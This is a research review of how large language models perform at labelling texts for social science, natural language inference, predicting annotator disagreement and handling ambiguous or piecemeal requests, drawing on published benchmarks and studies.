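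Cost is also a weaker reason to train a classifier here than it is with millions of reviews. Meher put the computing cost of fine-tuning at $5 to $15. Running Gemini once on the test set's 37,709 incidents would cost about $10, so a researcher who has no labels yet would save little by training a classifier.

The words in a sarcastic sentence may suggest the wrong label. "What a punctual train" is praise if the train was on time and a complaint if it was late, and the text may not say which. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, zero-shot ChatGPT had an F1 of 69 at spotting ironic tweets, compared with 79 for the trained T5. ChatGPT reached 84 when the prompt included five examples of each class, so some of its zero-shot errors came from not having examples of what the annotators counted as irony.

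More recent results on sarcasm are for recordings, where the clue may be in the voice or face. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best zero-shot model, with 30 billion weights, had a macro-F1 of 63% on one collection and 65% on another, while conventional classifiers reached 70% and 74%. The study did not include the largest commercial models. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), systems also get worse at detecting sarcasm when they move from, say, British English to varieties from countries where English is a second language.

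### How labelling errors change research conclusions

Social scientists usually want to know whether labels differ between groups rather than how a single tweet is labeled, and for that purpose the pattern of a model's errors matters more than their number. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 tweets from each of two parties, and 40% of each party's tweets are hostile. A model labels every tweet from party B correctly, but party A's tweets are often sarcastic, and the model labels 100 of its hostile tweets as friendly. The model is 95% accurate, yet it labels 30% of party A's tweets as hostile and 40% of party B's. This difference would be highly significant in a standard test, although it doesn't exist. If the model had instead missed 50 hostile tweets from each party, it would have labeled 35% of each party's tweets as hostile, and the comparison would have correctly shown no difference.

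*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the general condition that estimates are unbiased only if E[e | X] = 0, where e is the model's label minus the true label and X stands for the variables under study (here, the party). This means that the errors must average out to zero for every value of X. Models differ in how they break this condition. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a leniency bias, which can make an online platform look safer than it is, and a neutrality bias, which can make public opinion look less polarised. Switching models halfway through a project could therefore reverse the result, even if nothing else changed.

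Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusions change when models label the texts instead of people. ("Hacking" here refers to statistical results, not computer break-ins.) They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including those of Gilardi and colleagues, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "group A has more of this label than group B", once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions agreed.

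The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, for example, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and found a significant one in the wrong direction in 4%. Even some labels with an F1 of 96%, on one of the tweet tasks from Gilardi and colleagues, led to wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses.

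A dishonest researcher could produce many more false positives by trying several models and prompts and reporting only one. For 94% of hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%.

The 31% comes from hypotheses the team generated by splitting the datasets, about half of them by keyword, so it is not the share of published findings that are false. Real studies may test larger effects. Errors were most common near the threshold of significance, where a second team of human annotators would also overturn some results. The models are from 2025 or earlier and could write only 20 tokens per answer, which rules out reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank with size.

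Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, all of which use some human labels. The simplest is to analyse only the human-labelled texts. With 100 such texts, false positives fell to about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left false positives at 30% or more. Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points.

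Statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's bias and subtract it. In the example of the two parties, the researcher could check 100 random tweets from each. About 10 of party A's would be hostile tweets that the model had missed, so the estimate for party A would rise from 30% to about 40%, and the false difference would disappear. But with only 100 tweets, the correction has a standard error of about 3 points, twice that of the estimate from the full 1,000, so the researcher could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. In the experiments, the corrections also brought false positives down to or near the usual 5% but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 points compared with uncorrected mixing.

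## Can models tell whether one statement follows from another?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one statement, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. People do this whenever they check whether a contract allows something or whether a report supports a claim. Chang and colleagues listed it among the failures of large language models in 2023, and GPT-3 had already done poorly on it in 2020.

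The premise "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth" and the first two hypotheses below come from *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026). The third hypothesis, which is not from the paper, shows the remaining label.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An animal with a ball | Entailment | Every dog is an animal |
| A cat with a ball | Contradiction | The animal is a dog, not a cat |
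| A dog playing in a park | Neutral | The dog could be in a park or somewhere else |

"A cat with a ball" contradicts the premise only if both sentences describe the same scene. In strict logic, a cat with its own ball could be sitting next to the dog, so the label would be neutral. NLI tests usually use the ordinary reading rather than the strictly logical one, which is one reason people disagree about some labels.

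### What the benchmarks add

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) contains 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three more captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI (2018) used much the same method, but its premises come from nine sources of written and spoken English, so it covers far more than visible scenes.

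This method left clues to the answers in the hypotheses. In 2018, a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI right, compared with about 33% for guessing, according to *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026). Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, list some of the words that gave the answers away. In their SNLI data, 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, presumably because most people in the photographs were doing something, and saying they were asleep was an easy way to write a false caption.

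The clues became stronger when Proebsting and Poliak had language models write the hypotheses. BERT, trained on hypotheses alone, scored 72% on SNLI but between 86% and 96% on the sets written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. The same lack of variety that led models to compare time to a river so often also makes the hypotheses they write a poor test of inference.

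Two later benchmarks target such shortcuts. HANS (2019) consists of 30,000 sentence pairs that a program built from templates so that shared words are misleading. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020) collected its examples in three rounds. In each round, people wrote hypotheses meant to fool a particular model, and other people checked the ones that succeeded. The second and third rounds used stronger models trained on examples from earlier rounds. ANLI is therefore difficult by design, at least for models that resemble the ones its writers were trying to fool.

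### From poor scores to nearly 90%

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion weights. They used SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, where the model chooses which of two explanations better connects two events. They counted the option letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

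Zero-shot scores were poor on everything except αNLI. A single worked example improved them a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The best models then reached 80% to 90% on the easier sets. None got above 70% on ANLI, although the larger models scored far higher than a fine-tuned BERT.

One example can show a model what the labels mean and how to answer, but it can hardly teach inference, so the poor zero-shot scores were probably in large part a problem of format. Results for instruction-trained models support this. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 86.3% on MNLI zero-shot and 88.6% with three examples. That gain of about two points is far smaller than the base models' gain.

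Developers rarely report ANLI scores for new models. The 70% result is for base models from 2024, and I would not treat it as a limit on what reasoning models can do now.

Contamination could have inflated the high scores, since SNLI and MNLI had been online for years. Madaan and colleagues checked for it by looking for eight-token sequences that appeared in both a test item and the training data. They compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the items that had little or no overlap. The two scores were practically the same on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and αNLI. Many items did overlap, probably because their premises came from public texts, but a premise alone does not reveal the label.

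The team could run the check only on two models it had trained itself, with 8 and 70 billion weights, because the check requires access to the training data. It therefore doesn't rule out contamination in the six released models. For ANLI, almost every item shared some run of eight tokens with the training data, which left too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

### Are the remaining errors really errors?

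Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama model's answer differed from the official label, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. One item paired the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" with the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The official label was contradiction, but the model chose neutral. Of 100 people who labelled the same pair in an earlier study, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. In another case, the official label was neutral, but the model and 66 of the 100 people chose entailment.

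These 40 items have no comparison group. If 40 of the model's correct answers had seemed just as ambiguous, ambiguity would not explain the errors, and the paper includes one such answer. Better evidence is that the model's accuracy was often near the maximum on items where the 100 people agreed, and fell as their disagreement grew.

For about 1,500 MNLI pairs that were much harder than average, the team also replaced the official labels with the most common answer among the 100 people, which changed 32% of the labels. The largest model's score rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, so the new labels removed only about a sixth of its errors. Some of the votes were very close, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the labels were at fault. For one pair, 48 people chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral, so the new label would count more than half of them as wrong. As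 with model judges, we would need to know how often a single person matches the most common answer before calling 69.7% a poor score.

### Confusing a known fact with a conclusion

A model can also get the right label for a bad reason. If its training data included the fact that Google owns YouTube, it may answer that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" without using the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this tendency attestation bias and describes an experiment designed to isolate it.

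They used short pairs in which the premise and the hypothesis relate the same two things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". First they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the relation in the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of things, for example "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis was just as familiar, but it almost never followed from the new premise. They compared how often each model still answered "entails" for hypotheses it had called true and for those it had not.

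GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entails" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labeled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B, both base models, so the bias does not depend on instruction training. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

Some of these answers were correct, because the team found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. But these cases seem unlikely to account for the gap, since almost all of them would have to involve familiar hypotheses.

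A second experiment changed the names in each pair of statements without changing whether one followed from the other. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with obscure names and 55.3% with other well-known names. The model had evidently been using information it had learned about the original names.

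McKenna and colleagues found that models also use word frequency as a shortcut. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entails" whenever the premise uses the rarer expression. With random premises and placeholder names, the three models wrongly answered "entails" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis.

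The damage is clearest on pairs where familiarity suggests the wrong label. For example, "lions are fed on hay" entails "lions eat hay", even though the conclusion is false. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) split the same collection of pairs by whether familiarity agreed with the correct label. They scored models on a scale where 0 is no better than always answering "entails" and 100 is perfect. The instruction-trained Llama 3-70B scored 81 when familiarity agreed with the label and 0 when it didn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82 and 0.

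Liu and colleagues then used this bias to improve the model's answers. In the lion example, the model would first produce true premises of the same form, perhaps about horses and rabbits being fed on hay. It would then judge whether each premise entails its own conclusion, and the program would average the answers. Whatever follows from a true premise is also true, so a tendency to approve true statements now usually favours the right answer. Llama 3's overall score rose from 37 to 51, and its score on the unfavourable pairs rose from 0 to 24, which is still low.

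Both models predate reasoning models, and Liu and colleagues tested them zero-shot. A model that writes out why a premise does or doesn't support a conclusion might well avoid the error. The random-premise test would be a good way to check, because nearly all the correct answers are "no" and knowing facts is of little help.

### Shared words and stereotypes in newer models

HANS remains difficult for some fairly recent models. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-235B scored 76.2% zero-shot and 79.8% with three examples, again without reasoning. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, scored 73.7% and 76.5%. Since the labels in HANS follow from grammar, human disagreement is unlikely to explain many of these errors.

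Sun and colleagues also looked for the effect of shared words in GPT-5.1, using 3,000 MNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis shared more than 80% of their words. They chose equal numbers of pairs with each of the three labels, so an unbiased model should answer "entailment" about 33.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 43.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% in a similar sample with little overlap.

I find this less convincing than it looks, because balancing the labels can increase the share of wrong labels. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 high-overlap pairs are entailments, 50 are neutral and 50 are contradictions, and annotators wrongly mark 27 of the entailments as neutral. Then 27 of the 77 pairs marked neutral, or 35%, are entailments. In a balanced sample of these pairs, a perfect model would answer "entailment" about 45% of the time, although only a third of the pairs would have that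 label. GPT-5.1's tendency to answer "entailment" could therefore come from a shortcut, from bad labels or from both.

The way GPT-5.1's answers varied with occupation is harder to justify. In these pairs, the premise mentions someone's job but not their sex, and the hypothesis refers to a man. When the job was one that mostly men do, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 58.9% of pairs and "contradiction" for 34.8%. When it was one that mostly women do, such as nanny, the model answered "entailment" for 36.0% and "contradiction" for 57.7%. People could disagree about whether "the man" must be the nanny, but the answer should not depend on a stereotype about nannies.

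The study's main test combined five cues that all favour "entailment": shared words, similar meaning, a shorter hypothesis, a word like "might", and a man in a mostly male job. It had 6,000 pairs, with equal numbers of each label. Sun and colleagues also built a version with only three of the five cues in each pair.

| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
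|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The low scores on the right depend heavily on a debatable labeling choice. If the premise introduces Morgan, a plumber who builds furniture, and never uses "he", the official label for "He might build furniture" is neutral, because Morgan could be a woman. Most readers would take "he" to mean Morgan and answer "entailment". All the neutral pairs with five cues work this way. A model that answered "entailment" for these pairs and got everything else right would score 66.7%, not far above Claude's 63.4%.

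The models made real mistakes too, since they also got contradictions wrong more often than entailments. But the scores are poor evidence that several weak cues together overwhelm a model. I also disagree with Sun and colleagues that reasoning helps only a little. With three cues, it cut GPT-5.1's error rate from 29.3% to 12.1%.

### Mathematics and the hierarchy of words

Mathematical writing should suit NLI, because its terms have exact definitions. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, tested this with about 30 sentences from abstracts in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. For every sentence, three team members each wrote one hypothesis that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that was neutral, making 279 pairs. They tried to make the inferences depend on the wording rather than on knowledge of the mathematics.

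Ten models scored between 71.0% (Llama 2) and 91.0% (Claude 3), with GPT-4 at 88.5%. The test used so few pairs that Claude 3's score has a margin of error of more than three points. All ten date from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so the results don't show how current models would do.

Models had the most trouble with neutral pairs. Llama 3 got 97% of the contradictions right but only 48% of the neutral pairs, and it called 35% of the neutral pairs contradictions. In one neutral pair, the premise was "In the nilpotent case, this nerve is known to be a Kan complex" and the hypothesis was "This nerve is not known to be a Kan complex." The premise covers only one case and leaves the general question open, which a reader can see without knowing the terms. Models tended to ignore the restriction and answer "contradiction".

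In other cases, the right answer is debatable. The mathematicians thought that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, but the models did not. The mathematicians also held that a theorem about magnetic monopoles does not settle whether the result holds for monopoles in general. None of the first five models agreed. The team defended the human label by arguing that a mathematician who could prove the result for all monopoles would not have stated the weaker version.

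Some checks did not require people to judge difficult cases. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but when de Paiva and colleagues reversed the contradictory pairs, the models' answers changed in about a tenth of cases. They also tested whether models would label a statement as entailing itself, and got 3 wrong answers in 2,312 pairs. One of these answers described the two sentences as identical but labeled the relation neutral.

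The team also ran a new version of the old hypothesis-only test. They replaced every premise with the same unrelated statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits", and gave the pairs to four of the models. Between 96% and 100% of the answers were "neutral", which is correct. So these models did not guess the label from the hypothesis, as earlier classifiers had done with SNLI. The result doesn't rule out attestation bias, though, because the hypotheses were mostly about the contents of particular papers, which a model is unlikely to know as facts, and the dummy premise shared no names with them.

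Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez suspected that models misjudge entailment because they lack some of the relations between words or fail to use them. Entailment usually allows replacing a word with a more general one ("dog" with "animal"), but not with a more specific one ("animal" with "dog") or a different one of the same kind ("dog" with "cat"). Their program looked up the words of each premise and hypothesis in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and sorted the hypothesis words into four groups by their relation to the premise: more general or equivalent, different, more specific, or unconnected. The model answered once with each group in its prompt, and a decision tree (a set of yes-or-no rules learned from labelled pairs) combined the four answers into one.

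Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez tested only small models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Phi-3 families. Llama 3.1 improved from 63.1% to 74.7% on SNLI, but the medium-sized Phi-3 stayed at about 87%. On RTE, an older two-label benchmark, four of the six models showed no clear gain.

They concluded that the extra relations fill gaps in the models' knowledge, but most small models probably know that a dog is an animal. I think the decision tree may explain more of the improvement. When the team took a simple majority vote of the four answers on another benchmark, the results were about the same as without ConceptNet, or worse. The tree learned from labelled examples, so it could, for instance, correct for a model that answers "neutral" too rarely. On a set of 1,104 diagnostic pairs, adding all the sorted relations to Llama 3.2's prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 61.5%,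 and the full method with the tree reached 63.5%.

### Pattern matching or disputed labels?

Lappin (2026) argues in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that models do well at NLI on data like their training data but decline quickly on other data, and so rely on pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. By contrast, Madaan and colleagues' reading of the MNLI errors suggests that the best models made few clear mistakes on that benchmark.

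Lappin's June 2026 review relies on three studies for its evidence on NLI, two of which tested BERT, in 2019 and 2021. In one, BERT's accuracy dropped on unfamiliar datasets. In the other, BERT was trained on pairs of meaningless, corrupted sentences and still scored suspiciously well on normal ones. These results are good reasons to distrust a small classifier fine-tuned on one dataset, but they are little evidence about a general model that gets 86% on MNLI from an instruction alone.

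The third study, from 2024, used sentence pairs from computer science papers and included a human baseline. Experts had an F1 of 89 and non-experts 80. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, reached 77, and Llama 2, the better of the two prompted models, reached only 52. But Llama 2 was also the weakest of the ten models in the mathematical test, 20 points behind Claude 3. RoBERTa's score fell by only about two points on a part of the field it had not trained on.

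Disputed labels are a good explanation for errors on MNLI, where accuracy is high on pairs that people agree about. They don't explain errors on HANS, or answers that change when only the names do. Those changes are errors even if the label is wrong, because both versions have the same logic and should get the same answer. GPT-3.5 failed this test with India and Helsinki, several models from 2024 or earlier failed a similar one with reversed contradictions, and GPT-5.1 gave different answers for nannies and plumbers.

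## What do models do when a text has more than one reading?

"Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. A model could notice that the question is ambiguous, predict how readers would split between the two films, or ask the user which film they mean. A model that does one of these well may still fail at the others. For example, it may say the question is ambiguous when a researcher asks about it, yet answer "Scarlett Johansson" without comment when a user asks the question itself.

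### Why readers disagree

Readers can disagree even when a text is clear. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) reviews three causes of disagreement in natural language inference (NLI). Sometimes the text is ambiguous. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity he admires. Sometimes the instructions leave a gap, for example by not telling annotators whether two sentences describe the same person. Annotators also have different habits. Some accept a small unstated addition as implied, while others choose "entailment" just because the sentences share many words. Jayaweera and Dorr consider this last habit more likely an error than a real difference in interpretation.

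No established method separates these causes, so most tests measure total disagreement. A model that predicted it perfectly would also be predicting people's mistakes.

### One hundred labels per item

ChaosNLI is the standard dataset for studying disagreement. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built it for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. From SNLI and MNLI, they took only pairs on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed, so the dataset exaggerates how often people disagree. To keep out careless workers, they mixed in easy items with known answers and blocked anyone who got too many wrong.

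The extra labels showed that some splits were flukes. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other splits reflected real disagreement. When asked whether a person gliding with a parachute was "falling to safety", 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

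The shares of people who choose each label form a label distribution. To compare it with a model's probabilities, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, then

KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Suppose 60% of people choose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, while a model gives these labels probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% (invented numbers). The average of the two distributions, m, is 77.5%, 17% and 5.5%. The two KL terms are 0.077 and 0.118, and their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.098. Nie and colleagues report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.31 here. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no label in common. Under an accuracy measure, the model's answer would be correct because its top label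 matches the majority's.

As a human baseline, a second group of 100 people labeled 200 items from each source. The average distance between the two groups' labels was only 0.04 to 0.07, about what chance would produce between two samples of this size. The way people split over these sentences is therefore stable from one group to another. The fine-tuned classifiers of 2020, such as BERT, were much further from the human labels, at 0.21 or more. On MNLI, none of them beat a program that gave each label a probability of one third.

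This baseline is for a crowd, and no single person could match it. In the example above, someone certain of entailment would be 0.40 from the human distribution, further than the model.

### Can language models predict the split?

Chang and colleagues listed representing human disagreement among the tasks at which large language models failed in 2023. That year, Noah Lee, Na Min An and James Thorne tested this ability in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* They estimated the models' distributions over labels in two ways, from the probability given to each label and from repeated answers. Neither closely matched how people's answers were divided.

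On ChaosNLI, the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024 matched the distribution of human labels more closely than the older classifiers did, and more closely than giving every label equal probability would. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, and the match improved steadily during training. But even the largest model differed from people much more than two groups of people differ from each other.

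However, a model's probabilities may be the wrong thing to compare with human responses. A 95% probability for entailment can reflect near-certainty about the label rather than an estimate that 95% of readers would choose it. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore also asked models directly what share of annotators would say yes. These estimates were closer to the human shares than those from repeated sampling in more than 90% of matched comparisons.

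The study mainly tested whether reasoning helps. It compared three conditions: ordinary instruction-trained models answering directly, the same models prompted to think step by step, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and made the smaller models in the series by fine-tuning existing models on R1's output. The study tested each condition at five model sizes (8 to 671 billion weights), with and without examples in the prompt, and with two ways of getting the estimate, for a total of 60 settings. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, but not NLI.

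Step-by-step prompting brought the ordinary models' predictions closer to how human annotators were split in about 70% of comparisons. On items that split annotators nearly evenly, the reasoning models beat ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1 applied the annotation guidelines as if everyone would understand them the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account.

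They concluded that this kind of training makes models worse at predicting disagreement, but their results support a narrower claim, because the reasoning models' estimates were closer in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items. The contested set included only items where between a third and two thirds of annotators said yes, so a program that always predicted 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Every type of model did worse than that, with an average error of 19 points or more across the five sizes.

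A system can score well on contested preferences between chatbot answers by predicting cautiously. ModernBERT, a small classifier fine-tuned on human labels, had the lowest average error of any system on these items, at 9 points. But on random items from the same dataset, its predictions had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much people disagreed. The reasoning models' real weakness may be that they predict too much agreement on contested items, which matters if a company uses them to decide which cases people should review.

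Using a larger model does not reliably help either. In the same study, larger models were clearly better at predicting the majority's answer, but the gain was smaller and less consistent on contested items. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) found similarly mixed results with 300 video posts about a German state election. On the three questions that divided annotators most, such as whether a post was intolerant, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights mostly matched or beat the version with 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the largest model usually did best.

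Information about the annotators helps more. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted both the label distribution and each annotator's own label, on datasets covering sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases and NLI. The two best systems overall were language models given examples of how each annotator had labelled other items. One of the teams found that these examples improved its results a lot, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference.

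On the NLI and paraphrase data, which had only 500 items each and the same four annotators throughout, a small model based on BERT did better. It got 12% of the individual NLI labels wrong, while the two overall leaders got 23% and 27% wrong. Another team tied for first on the NLI distributions by having a language model write 128 explanations per item and measuring how much they differed in meaning. But every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so these results show that systems can learn the habits of known readers. The competition did not test the harder task of predicting how readers who are not in the training data will interpret a text.

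### Do models notice ambiguity?

AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous natural language inference (NLI) pairs, was an early test of whether models notice ambiguity. Alisa Liu and colleagues published it in 2023 in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Jayaweera and Dorr report that models remained below human accuracy on it.

More recent tests mostly use questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether each of 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset was ambiguous. Annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous. Some of these leave out a date, such as "Who was the president?", and others leave out a place or the version of a film.

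Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so these figures overstate how well they could tell the two apart. For example, a model that recognises 70% of the ambiguous questions and 40% of the clear ones averages 55%, when guessing would average 50%. GPT-4 made the opposite error, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

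Some of these errors may come from the dataset. Tang and colleagues found annotation mistakes in AmbigQA and built a hand-checked set of 100 questions, mostly from the same source. They then asked models to list all the valid answers, which is a harder task. To avoid counting a lack of knowledge as a failure to see other readings, they included only answers that the model could give once the question spelled out the reading, for example by naming the 1967 film.

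With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 had an average F1 of 68 out of 100 on the checked questions and listed exactly the right answers for 35% of them. It often missed a reading it could have answered or added one that wasn't valid. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, had an F1 of 23.

### Do models ask which reading the user means?

When Su and Cardie had the same ten models answer the questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, on about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made the models ask even less often, perhaps because a passage about one reading makes the question look unambiguous.

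The prompt asked for an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The study also sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no separate category for a response that names both actors and says which film each was in. Some responses counted as failures to ask may therefore have been helpful.

Models ask for clarification much more often when a test presents asking as an option. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,020 ambiguous requests and has the model choose between asking and answering. The ten models tested chose correctly on the first turn in 53% to 89% of cases. The test then adds a simulated reply from one of six types of user, and the model chooses again. The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly.

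| User's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69% | 37% | 49% | 97% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 41% | 36% | 15% | 73% |
| Vague | Ask | 82% | 95% | 96% | 37% |
| Off topic | Ask | 89% | 96% | 95% | 60% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82% | 92% | 97% | 42% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 70% | 94% | 84% | 39% |

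Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but in this table only the small Qwen model clearly does. Claude asked another question in 63% of cases where the user had just given a precise reply, and Gemini did so in 85% of cases where the user had refused to say more. A program that always asked would be right for four of the six user types, or about 67% of the time, while the ten models' average scores ranged from 58% to 77%.

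The team also reports that models get worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1's score falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. But for all ten models, multiplying the first-turn score by the model's average across the user types gives a result within a point of the second-turn score (for GPT-4.1, 0.777 × 0.721 = 0.56). This suggests that a conversation counts as correct on the second turn only if both choices were correct. If so, much of the fall would occur even if the model were equally good on every turn.

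Luo and colleagues improved two small models by splitting the decision into steps: extracting what the user has said, guessing the type of user, tracking what is missing and then choosing. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 71% to 88%. The method chose among the same six user types the team had used to build the test, so the gain might be smaller with real users.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

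Many requests are ambiguous only because the user hasn't finished explaining them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when the missing details arrive later. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

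In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message might say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 melt each hour.

The 15 models scored on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when they got an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query for 93% of the complete instructions but 46% of the piecemeal ones. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. The scoring was lenient, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct.

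The team ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had lost the ability to do the task or become erratic. The score near the top of each set of ten (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on chance. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models answering early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then holding on to them. Making token selection less random helped little.

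They also tried two remedies on a pair of models, using the four tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong:

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
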